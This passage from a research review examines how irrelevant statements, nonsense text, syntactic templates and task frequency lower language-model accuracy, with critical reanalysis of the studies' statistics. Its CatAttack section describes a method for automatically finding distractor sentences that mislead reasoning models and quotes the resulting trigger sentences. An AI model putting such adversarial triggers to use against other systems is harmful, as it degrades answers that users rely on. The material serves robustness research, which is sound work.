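| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
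| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The often-quoted 65% drop matches Phi-3-mini's fall from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K. All the drops in the table are too large to be sampling error, unlike most of the drops from changing names and numbers.

Two further experiments changed the solved examples. In one, all eight examples were versions of the test problem with different numbers and no irrelevant statement, so the model saw the correct steps eight times. The stronger models' accuracy stayed within a standard deviation of its earlier level, though some weaker models improved a great deal. In the other, the examples were different GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the irrelevant statement. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models have a deeper fault that examples cannot correct.

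### GSM-IC, an earlier test

Solved examples had helped in an earlier test by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), described in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K's training set and added one irrelevant sentence to each, before the question. For example, a problem about tickets for fairground rides might gain a sentence about a stranger's shoe size or how far a neighbour rides to the bus station. Varying the topic, name and number in the added sentence produced 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC, from which the researchers tested a sample of 4,000.

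With a chain-of-thought prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Part of this drop comes from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, whereas Codex scored 60.3% with the same prompt on a wider set of GSM8K problems. If researchers select problems because a model solved them, almost any change to the wording is likely to lower the score.

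Selection does not explain the differences between kinds of sentence, because the researchers added every kind to the same collection of problems:

| Feature of the added sentence | Accuracy if yes | Accuracy if no |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic of the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Names a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Contains a number of similar size to the others | 70.2% | 74.6% |

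Codex improved from 72.4% to 76.8% when the solved example in the prompt also contained an irrelevant sentence. It reached 77.8% when the prompt instead told it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and 88.1% when the researchers took the majority vote of 20 answers. A gain of 4.4 points from a better example would be hard to detect in GSM-NoOp, where the standard deviation across sets is about 4 points, so these results conflict less with Apple's than they seem to.

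Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every sampled version, or 30 with voting. Each problem had about 40 versions with different added sentences, so occasional errors may partly explain these low counts.

### Two explanations for the errors

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models convert statements into operations without understanding them. If a remark about some of the items meant subtracting in many training problems, a model might learn to subtract whenever such a remark appears. The researchers also often saw models treat a "discount" as multiplication, whatever the context.

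The GSM-IC results are evidence against a literal version of this account, in which a model uses every number it reads. Most of the off-topic sentences also contained numbers, but they lowered accuracy much less than the on-topic ones. Some wrong answers also didn't use the added number. In a problem about soap that costs $8 a bar and lasts two months, the added sentence described a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. The correct cost for a year is $48. One prompting method led Codex to use the 10 and answer $960, but another led it to answer $96, which is $8 times 12 and doesn't account for each bar lasting two months.

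Another explanation is that models assume the statement is relevant. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader might suppose that Oliver threw the small kiwis away. How well this excuses the error depends on the problem, as three of the published failures show:

| Problem | Added statement | Intended answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many kiwis does Oliver have? | Five were smaller than average | 190 | 185 |
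| How much more do 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3? | We plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins | $60 | $39 |
| What does Liam pay now for school supplies at the listed prices? | Prices were 10% cheaper last year | $291 | $261.90 |

The original wording includes the donation in the question, so a reader could reasonably think the question asks how much food remains. The case for subtracting the small kiwis is weaker. Liam's problem gives today's prices and asks what he pays today, so no sensible reading calls for last year's prices. The most accurate model in the study, o1-preview, made this mistake.

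*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested the relevance explanation on newer models. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable solver might use each statement and classed only 117 as irrelevant. One of these mentioned three unpaid days off in February, in a problem about a later month. Among the statements a solver might use, one said officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his score.

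With all 945 statements, the drop in accuracy was nearly the same as in Apple's study. With the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. Many of the 117 statements contained numbers, so these models evidently don't turn every number into an operation. The result also fits the idea that they use a statement when it might matter and ignore it when it doesn't.

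Using a language model as the auditor could have removed the most distracting statements along with the ambiguous ones, because a statement that leads one model into a needless calculation may also lead another to judge the calculation necessary. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the statements compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only weakly (kappa = 0.32). But the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, so the finding doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's stricter standard. Human judgements of the same statements would be a better test.

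The assumption of relevance also does not easily explain the results of Apple's second experiment on solved examples. A reasonable reader who sees eight solutions that each ignore a stated detail should conclude that details in this test can be irrelevant, yet Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 did not improve. Both were small models from 2024, and they may have lacked an ability that frontier models now have.

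Small models trained to reason still lose accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting statements to Bengali maths problems and found that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models. Qwen2.5-3B, a standard model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one benchmark. Statements about a related person or object were the most harmful, with error rates of 46 to 94%. *DAGGER* attributes this to difficulty separating the quantities that belong to the question's subject from those that belong to others. Bengali may have made that harder, since small models have seen relatively little of it.

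### How people handle unnecessary numbers

People make similar mistakes. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (*When and why people perform mindless math*, 2022) asked 102 people how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box that measures three feet each way. Of these, 54% multiplied the sides and answered 27, while 26% recognised that an empty box contains no dirt.

The researchers then gave 1,794 people one of three problems, each with either easy or harder numbers. The table shows how many gave the answer that came from an unnecessary calculation:

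| Problem | Unnecessary calculation | Easy numbers | Harder numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joey buys only chips, but the problem also gives the prices of water and gum. What did he spend? | Adding all three prices | 23% | 37% |
| Billy has some pens and gives away some pencils. How many pens are left? | Subtracting the pencils | 10% | 27% |
| Toilet rolls go into boxes and boxes go into crates. How many boxes are needed? | Working out the crates | 7% | 24% |

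The unnecessary calculations produced 91% of the wrong answers, so most of the errors were not random slips. People also made these calculations more often when they were harder, which suggests that people weren't just saving effort. Lawson and colleagues argue that numbers in a problem prompt people to calculate and distract them from what the problem asks. Mirzadeh and colleagues give a similar account of language models.

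People may calculate because they assume the experimenter included the numbers for a reason. To test this, the researchers let 602 people choose the three prices in the chips problem from menus. Most still added them up, 53% with round numbers and 68% with less round ones. Participants had no reason to think the numbers they had picked themselves were meaningful, but they could still assume the water and gum mattered because the researchers had chosen to mention them.

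For school pupils, the two explanations may be equivalent. *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes these problems hard, reports that extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe a solution should use every number. They therefore assume each number is relevant and look for an operation to perform on it. A language model trained on the same kind of problem could learn the same habit.

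Not every study finds that irrelevant numbers cause trouble. In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, pupils in grades 3 to 6 did about as well on problems with irrelevant numbers as on standard ones (p = 0.42). On a related task, Webson, Loo and colleagues found that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and did well on the actual task (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*).

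Between 7 and 68% of Lawson and colleagues' participants made an unnecessary calculation, depending on the problem and its numbers. GPT-4o got 37% of the GSM-NoOp problems wrong. Phi-3-mini, Gemma2-9B-it and Llama3-8B-instruct got about 80% wrong, but they got 19 to 25% wrong even without the added statement. The problems given to people and models differ too much for a close comparison, but people make this kind of error often enough that it doesn't prove an inability to reason.

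### CatAttack: trivia and misleading hints

A solver could reasonably think that the size of a kiwi matters, but not that a fact about cats bears on a coin toss. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a reasoning model at the end of any maths problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to attack, so their method, CatAttack, did most of the searching on a cheaper model:

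1. GPT-4o added text to a problem that DeepSeek V3, a model without long reasoning, had solved.
2. DeepSeek V3 answered the altered problem, and a model judge compared its answer with the correct one.
3. If the answer was still correct, GPT-4o revised the text, up to 20 times.
4. The researchers gave the successful versions to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

The search succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those altered problems also led R1 to a wrong answer. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the problems that misled R1 had kept their original meaning. The researchers therefore set aside the changes specific to one problem and chose three general sentences: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

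They added these sentences to 225 new problems and tested R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table shows each error rate as a multiple of the rate on the unaltered problems:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Error with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

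The combined effect tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. This is an increase of 200%, or about seven more wrong answers on the 225 problems. Rajeev and colleagues, however, describe it as an increase of more than 300%, and The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported "300 percent more errors".

Even this overstates the effect, because the 4.5% includes every problem the model got wrong with at least one of the three sentences. A model with an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt would make at least one error in three attempts on 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of problems, even with no added sentences. For the smaller model, whose original error rate was about 2.8%, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported rate was 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same difficult problems, which would lower the rate expected from chance, so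 the sentences may still have had some effect. The rows for single sentences are a fairer guide to the size of that effect.

Those rows give little support to the claim in Rajeev and colleagues' abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. That sentence did not raise R1's error rate, while the suggestion of 175 raised it from 1.5% to about 3%. Unlike the trivia, the suggestion proposes an answer, which a person who trusted the questioner might also take seriously. But models don't simply copy the number. In the published example, where the correct answer is 171.43, DeepSeek V3 changed its answer to 160.

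The added sentences also made answers longer. R1's answers were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28.0% of cases and more than twice as long in 16.2%. The figures were 26.4% and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1, and 16.8% and 6.0% for o3-mini. Answer length also varies when a model answers the same unaltered problem again, so some of these increases would have happened anyway. Rajeev and colleagues state that people would ignore the sentences, but they did not test this.

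### Meaningless text and changes that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions. The words were random strings of three to eight letters, so they contained no facts, numbers or hints. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Most of the models ran without reasoning, and the rest ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

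For question i, let bᵢ be the share of correct answers without the added text and cᵢ the share with it. Zhang and colleagues' measure of instability is the average of |cᵢ − bᵢ|, in which gains and losses add up instead of cancelling. Another measure is the average loss on the 10% of questions that suffer most. These are the results for MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst 10% |
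|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. The 10% of questions whose accuracy rose most and the 10% whose accuracy fell most accounted for 88% of the total change in both directions.

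To separate these changes from random variation between runs, Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, random variation alone will make two sets of 20 runs differ by about 13 points on average. To estimate this noise, they repeatedly drew both sets from the runs without added text and calculated the same measures. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 6.7 points, and subtracting 2.1 points of noise leaves the 4.6 in the table.

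Picking the worst questions exaggerates their losses, because models did badly on some of them by chance. The researchers therefore also used half of the runs to choose the worst 10% and the other half to measure the loss. GPT-5.4 still lost 29.0 points on these questions and GPT-5.5 lost 12.0. Within each model, the changes on individual questions also correlated between the two halves, averaging 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, which random variation between runs wouldn't produce.

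The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can hide a weak correlation, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 would have measured at least 0.22. A tester therefore can't find one model's vulnerable questions by trying the questions on another.

Neither explanation for the kiwi errors can account for these changes, since random letters contain no number to calculate with and no statement to interpret. The changes were also only weakly related to whether a question was ambiguous. They tended to be larger when the model had been unsure of the answer (a correlation of 0.21), which fits the low-confidence explanation of sensitivity to prompt templates. But uncertainty did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

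Instability appeared with as few as ten tokens of invented words. It also appeared with web pages and with earlier questions and answers, which are closer to what a model receives in a long conversation. For GPT-5.4, ten tokens and 10,000 tokens mostly affected different questions, with a correlation of 0.08. Any extra sentence may therefore change a few answers, even if its content isn't distracting, so a test like CatAttack needs a neutral sentence for comparison.

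Reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it. In GPT-5.4, even low reasoning effort sharply lowered both measures and raised accuracy without the added text from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst 10% from 19.7 to 6.4. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, the added text caused almost no calculation errors in GPT-5.4, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

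## Sentence structure used as a cue to the answer

If most geography questions in the training data share one sentence pattern, a model may learn to connect that pattern with geography and answer from it, even when the words mean something else. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but means nothing.

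### Syntactic templates

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech. Both Paris questions have the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a subject if it is much more common in that subject than in the data as a whole. Suppose 4% of all questions are about geography, and the Paris template appears in 60% of geography questions but only 5% of all questions. By Bayes' rule, a question with this template has a 0.60 × 0.04/0.05 = 48% chance of being about geography, so the template helps a model predict the subject even without using the words.

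The researchers wrote five versions of each prompt:

| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Where is Paris located? |
| Synonym | Words, but not the template or meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | Words and meaning, but not the template | Where is Paris undefined? |
| Disfluent | Random words fill the same template | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
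| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

A model that relies on the template should keep answering "France" in the antonym and disfluent conditions, but so should a model that has memorised that Paris goes with France. To tell these apart, the researchers also put the same pair of names into a template from another subject. Accuracy should fall if the model relies on the template and stay the same if it has memorised the pair.

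### The controlled experiment

Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters further training (fine-tuning) on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. The facts fell into 17 categories, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a film's genre, and each category had its own template. For countries, one prompt was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model had to complete with "France".

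These are the accuracies of the instruction-trained models, first with the category's own template and then with one from another category:

| Condition | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
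| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The models scored 0.90 to 0.94 on exact, synonym and antonym prompts written in their own category's template. Using another category's template lowered these scores by 0.37 to 0.54. Versions without instruction training lost 0.45 to 0.57. Neither instruction training nor greater size removed the effect, though the larger models did better on paraphrases of a category's own template.

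The results for disfluent prompts don't fit the Paris example. These prompts, which put random words in the right grammatical order, produced the expected answer at most 24% of the time, so the sequence of parts of speech was rarely enough by itself. Disfluent prompts also replace most of the small words, such as "is" and "a", that synonym and antonym prompts keep, so the models may have relied on those words as much as on the grammar.

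High scores on antonym prompts are also weaker evidence than they seem. For example, the antonym version of the country prompt is "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment is close to having an association, so "France" is still a reasonable completion.

### A correlation with no exceptions

The correlation is nearly perfect in the training set, which is rare in real data. The researchers also worded every prompt neutrally to avoid hinting at the subject, so apart from the name itself, the template is the only clue to whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a genre.

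Some of the recorded errors fit this explanation. One test put the United Kingdom and its capital, London, in the template for countries, and the model answered "England". In another, the model completed a prompt about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain", because the prompt used a template that training had paired with questions about what kind of thing something is. These answers show that the models learned what each template meant in the training set, but not that a template would outweigh a clearly worded question.

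When two features always occur together in the training data, a model cannot learn from that data which one matters. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trained a language model to separate code from prose, using examples in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted them by language rather than by whether the text was code.

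Weaker correlations can also reduce accuracy. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used data about invented people and varied how strongly question templates correlated with an attribute such as profession. As the correlation strengthened, accuracy fell on people the model should have known. The OLMo result is therefore less likely to depend on a perfect correlation, but the study does not show how strong such correlations are in ordinary training data.

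### Mixed results on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that they had not trained themselves. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks in which each task has a fixed set of templates. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Another, e-SNLI, asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows accuracy on synonym prompts:

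| Model | Tweets, own template | Tweets, other template | e-SNLI, own template | e-SNLI, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Llama-4-Maverick barely changed on synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. On antonym prompts about tweets, however, it fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

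The results table gives no sample sizes, but they appear to be very small. Llama's four scores for tweets with their own templates (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth, and its four scores with other templates are all multiples of one ninth. If each score is based on only six or nine prompts, respectively, Llama's antonym score fell from 4 out of 6 to 2 out of 9, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test).

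The way the researchers sorted the templates is a more serious problem. They couldn't determine which templates went with which subject in each model's training data, so they used the model's own answers. If a model labelled a tweet correctly under a template's exact wording, they counted that template as belonging to the subject, and otherwise as foreign. They also dropped tweets that the model got right under every template.

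This selection would produce a drop in any model that is sensitive to prompts. If a model fails under one template because the layout is confusing, it will probably fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, since the layout is unchanged. The test would then count that failure as reliance on syntax. OLMo-2-7B's fall from 0.85 to 0.48 could therefore come from reliance on syntax or from the template effects that FormatSpread and later studies measured.

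Another reason Shaib and colleagues call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative is that nobody outside OpenAI and Meta knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also found that associations between syntax and subject matter can affect whether a model refuses a request.

Kostić and colleagues found that changing sentence structure caused existing models only small losses on ordinary benchmarks. The losses should have been large if the models relied heavily on grammatical patterns.

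### Sensible answers to garbled questions

Answering "France" to a garbled question about Paris may not be a mistake at all. Listeners constantly repair what they hear. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes this as inference over a noisy channel, in which the listener looks for the intended message m that best explains the words received, u:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m).

P(m) is how likely someone is to mean m, and P(u | m) is how likely someone who means m is to write the words u. Suppose people want to know where Paris is located 10,000 times as often as they want to know where it is undefined, but those who mean the literal question are 500 times as likely to write "Where is Paris undefined?" The odds are then 20 to 1 that a person who writes this wants the location. A helpful reply might also mention the odd wording, but Shaib and colleagues trained their OLMo models only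 to complete a sentence.

Repair is a fault when the unusual reading is the intended one. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested models on implausible sentences, with and without a simultaneous second task. With the second task, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini shifted towards plausible readings and more often answered that a sentence did not have its literal, implausible meaning. Some of GPT-4o-mini's replies in Shaib and colleagues' test look like the same fault. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, it answered that the attitude was positive.

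Grammar also carries information about meaning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced the content words of English texts with invented ones and asked models to translate them back. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". They argue that pattern matching should be seen as an ingredient of intelligence rather than a substitute for it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly proposes that people and language models both depend on pattern matching because it suits everyday problems.

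Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested how well GPT-5.1 could translate 150 passages whose content words had been replaced with nonsense. Its translations averaged 0.59 on a scale of similarity in meaning to the original passage, compared with 0.43 for a random passage of the same genre. Passages with a larger share of function words, such as "the" and "of", were easier to recover. Memorisation explains the near-perfect translations of famous books, but the model also recovered much of the meaning of unpublished student essays. Only reasoning models did the task well, and Shaib and colleagues did not test any reasoning models.

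A model that ignored sentence structure would lose this information. However, the invented words in these experiments have no meaning that could contradict the structure, unlike "undefined" in the antonym test.

### Correlations in real training data

The best evidence that spurious correlations affect ordinary questions comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study examined Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all of its training data. About 250 of the 940,000 examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions. For example, if a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should reply that he did not.

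Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. This answer can't be excused as an attempt to repair a garbled question, because the question is clear and its premise is true.

To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models denied true inventions less often when the training data contained fewer rejections of false claims, or when it also included questions about true inventions with correct answers. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The cue combines the form of the question with words such as "invent", so it is broader than a sequence of parts of speech. But the experiment shows that a spurious correlation in a tiny share of realistic training data can cause wrong answers.

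Formatting can also be a cue. Tülu 3's training data included text-extraction tasks with labels such as "Context:" and one-word answers. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into that style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens, often skipping its working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

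In another test, the cue was LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets used LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that dataset, 65% of the solutions called a Python algebra program. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions made Tülu 3 write such calls 50% more often. The model had no access to the program, so it made up the results, and its accuracy fell.

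Frontier models from late 2025 made similar mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that made models wrongly contradict users. Of the 75 prompts it returned for each model, 52% caused this error in Haiku 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was looking for failures, ordinary users would see far fewer. Small changes of wording reduced the failure rate only slightly, which suggests that the models were reacting to something more general than an exact phrase. Murray and colleagues traced the cause in Tülu 3, but outsiders cannot do the same for these models without the companies' training data.

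### Signals of truth inside the model

All of these tests examine a model's answers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether unfamiliar wording also weakens the knowledge behind the answers. They used probes, small classifiers used to predict a property from a model's internal activity.

As a model processes a statement, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A researcher collects the activations for many statements, labels each statement true or false, and fits the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

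p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one.

Haller and colleagues altered statements from four datasets with typos, extra punctuation, negation, machine translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the film character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by their perplexity:

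perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity closely followed how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

The researchers trained new probes on each altered set. This matters because a probe trained on clean text could fail on typos simply because the activations had moved. If a new probe also fails, the true and false statements have become harder to separate.

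Llama-3.1-8B initially separated true from false statements with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics. The separation weakened as the statements' perplexity rose, whether it was measured with linear probes, with more complex probes or by asking the model if the statement was true. The same happened across ten models and on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, so a correct benchmark answer did not imply a stable internal signal.

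The size of the effect is less certain. For one probe on MMLU, Haller and colleagues report a slope of −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. By the same measure, Llama-3.1-70B was the least robust model and Gemma-3-4B the most, but larger Llama models seemed slightly more robust when asked directly about truth.

Unfamiliarity does not explain every result. Translation hardly changed perplexity but weakened the signal more than other changes did, while negation affected neither. Some topics with unfamiliar wording, such as electrical engineering, were robust, and some with familiar wording, such as American history, were fragile. The researchers acknowledge that the typos and added punctuation were artificial. Heavy noise may also remove information anyone would need to judge a statement.

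### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses that information to answer. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, where how well probes could read syntax from a model did not explain the model's performance on syntax tests.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the information may be in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail while a linear method can still recover the truth from the same model. A probe can also learn a spurious correlation. If the true answer always matches the answer the model was told to give, the probe may track either one, and you can only tell which by testing cases where they differ.

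Earlier studies of how models represent truth typically examined a single layer, so Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 they classified nearly all negated statements backwards, which would happen if they had learned only whether the city and country belonged together. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well. The signal appeared in later layers for arithmetic and for counting cities in a list. Haller and colleagues chose one layer for each combination of model and probe, so some of the weakening they found could be because altered text takes more layers to interpret.

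*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained models to give wrong answers and found a direction in their activations that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly. On paraphrased questions, the same direction had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59. Unlike Haller and colleagues, who retrained their probes, the researchers did not fit a new direction to the paraphrases, so the signal could have moved without becoming weaker.

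*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results, with evidence that models contain some directions that track truth across many kinds of statement and others that do so for only one kind. A probe trained on narrow data can pick up a narrow direction and fail on other kinds of statement, even if the model also has a more general direction.

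## Familiar tasks in versions rare in training data

Besides sentence patterns, a model can learn from its training data how often each kind of task, and each possible answer, appears there. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this frequency should affect a model's accuracy even on tasks with a fixed rule and a single right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.

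Part of their argument is about practice. Internet text contains many examples of common tasks, so a model learns them better than rare ones. The rest concerns the answers. When a model is unsure which answer fits an input, it should lean towards text that is common anyway. This follows from the same form of Bayes' rule that describes how listeners repair garbled sentences, with the answer in place of the intended message and the input in place of the words received:

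P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

One of the test sentences ended with "a very beige responsibility". The researchers wrote it in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "beige" became "orvtr". With perfect knowledge of the cipher, "big" would be impossible, because it would have become "ovt". But suppose a model knows the cipher imperfectly and treats "orvtr" as only 10 times as likely to stand for "beige" as for "big". Suppose also that "big" is 100 times as likely as "beige" in a sentence like this. The odds are then

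100 × 1/10 = 10 to 1

in favour of the wrong answer. GPT-4 did write "big".

By the same calculation, the bias should disappear if the model knew the cipher well enough to favour "beige" by 1,000 to 1, because the right answer would then win by 10 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does so. They predict that rare tasks are harder for a model than common ones of equal complexity, without claiming that models cannot do them.

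### Shift ciphers and other simple tasks

To test the prediction, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 common and rare versions of the same tasks. These were GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Letters moved 13 places | 51% | Letters moved 2 places | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
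| Calculate a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encode in Pig Latin | Ending "-ay" | 39% | Ending "-uv" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it appear wherever someone gives a temperature in both units, while the rare formula has no special use.

GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". For numbers, "descending order" was only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82% on the two tasks, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself. Poor spelling doesn't explain GPT-4's errors on the letter tasks either, because it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token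 words correctly.

The results for ciphers were the most extreme. Of the 25 possible shifts, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 3% on all the others. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the three most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. Yet GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, well above its score on rot-13, which is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that shifts of 1 and 3 appear more often in texts that explain ciphers. If so, those explanations may have helped GPT-4 more than the larger number of rot-13 examples did.

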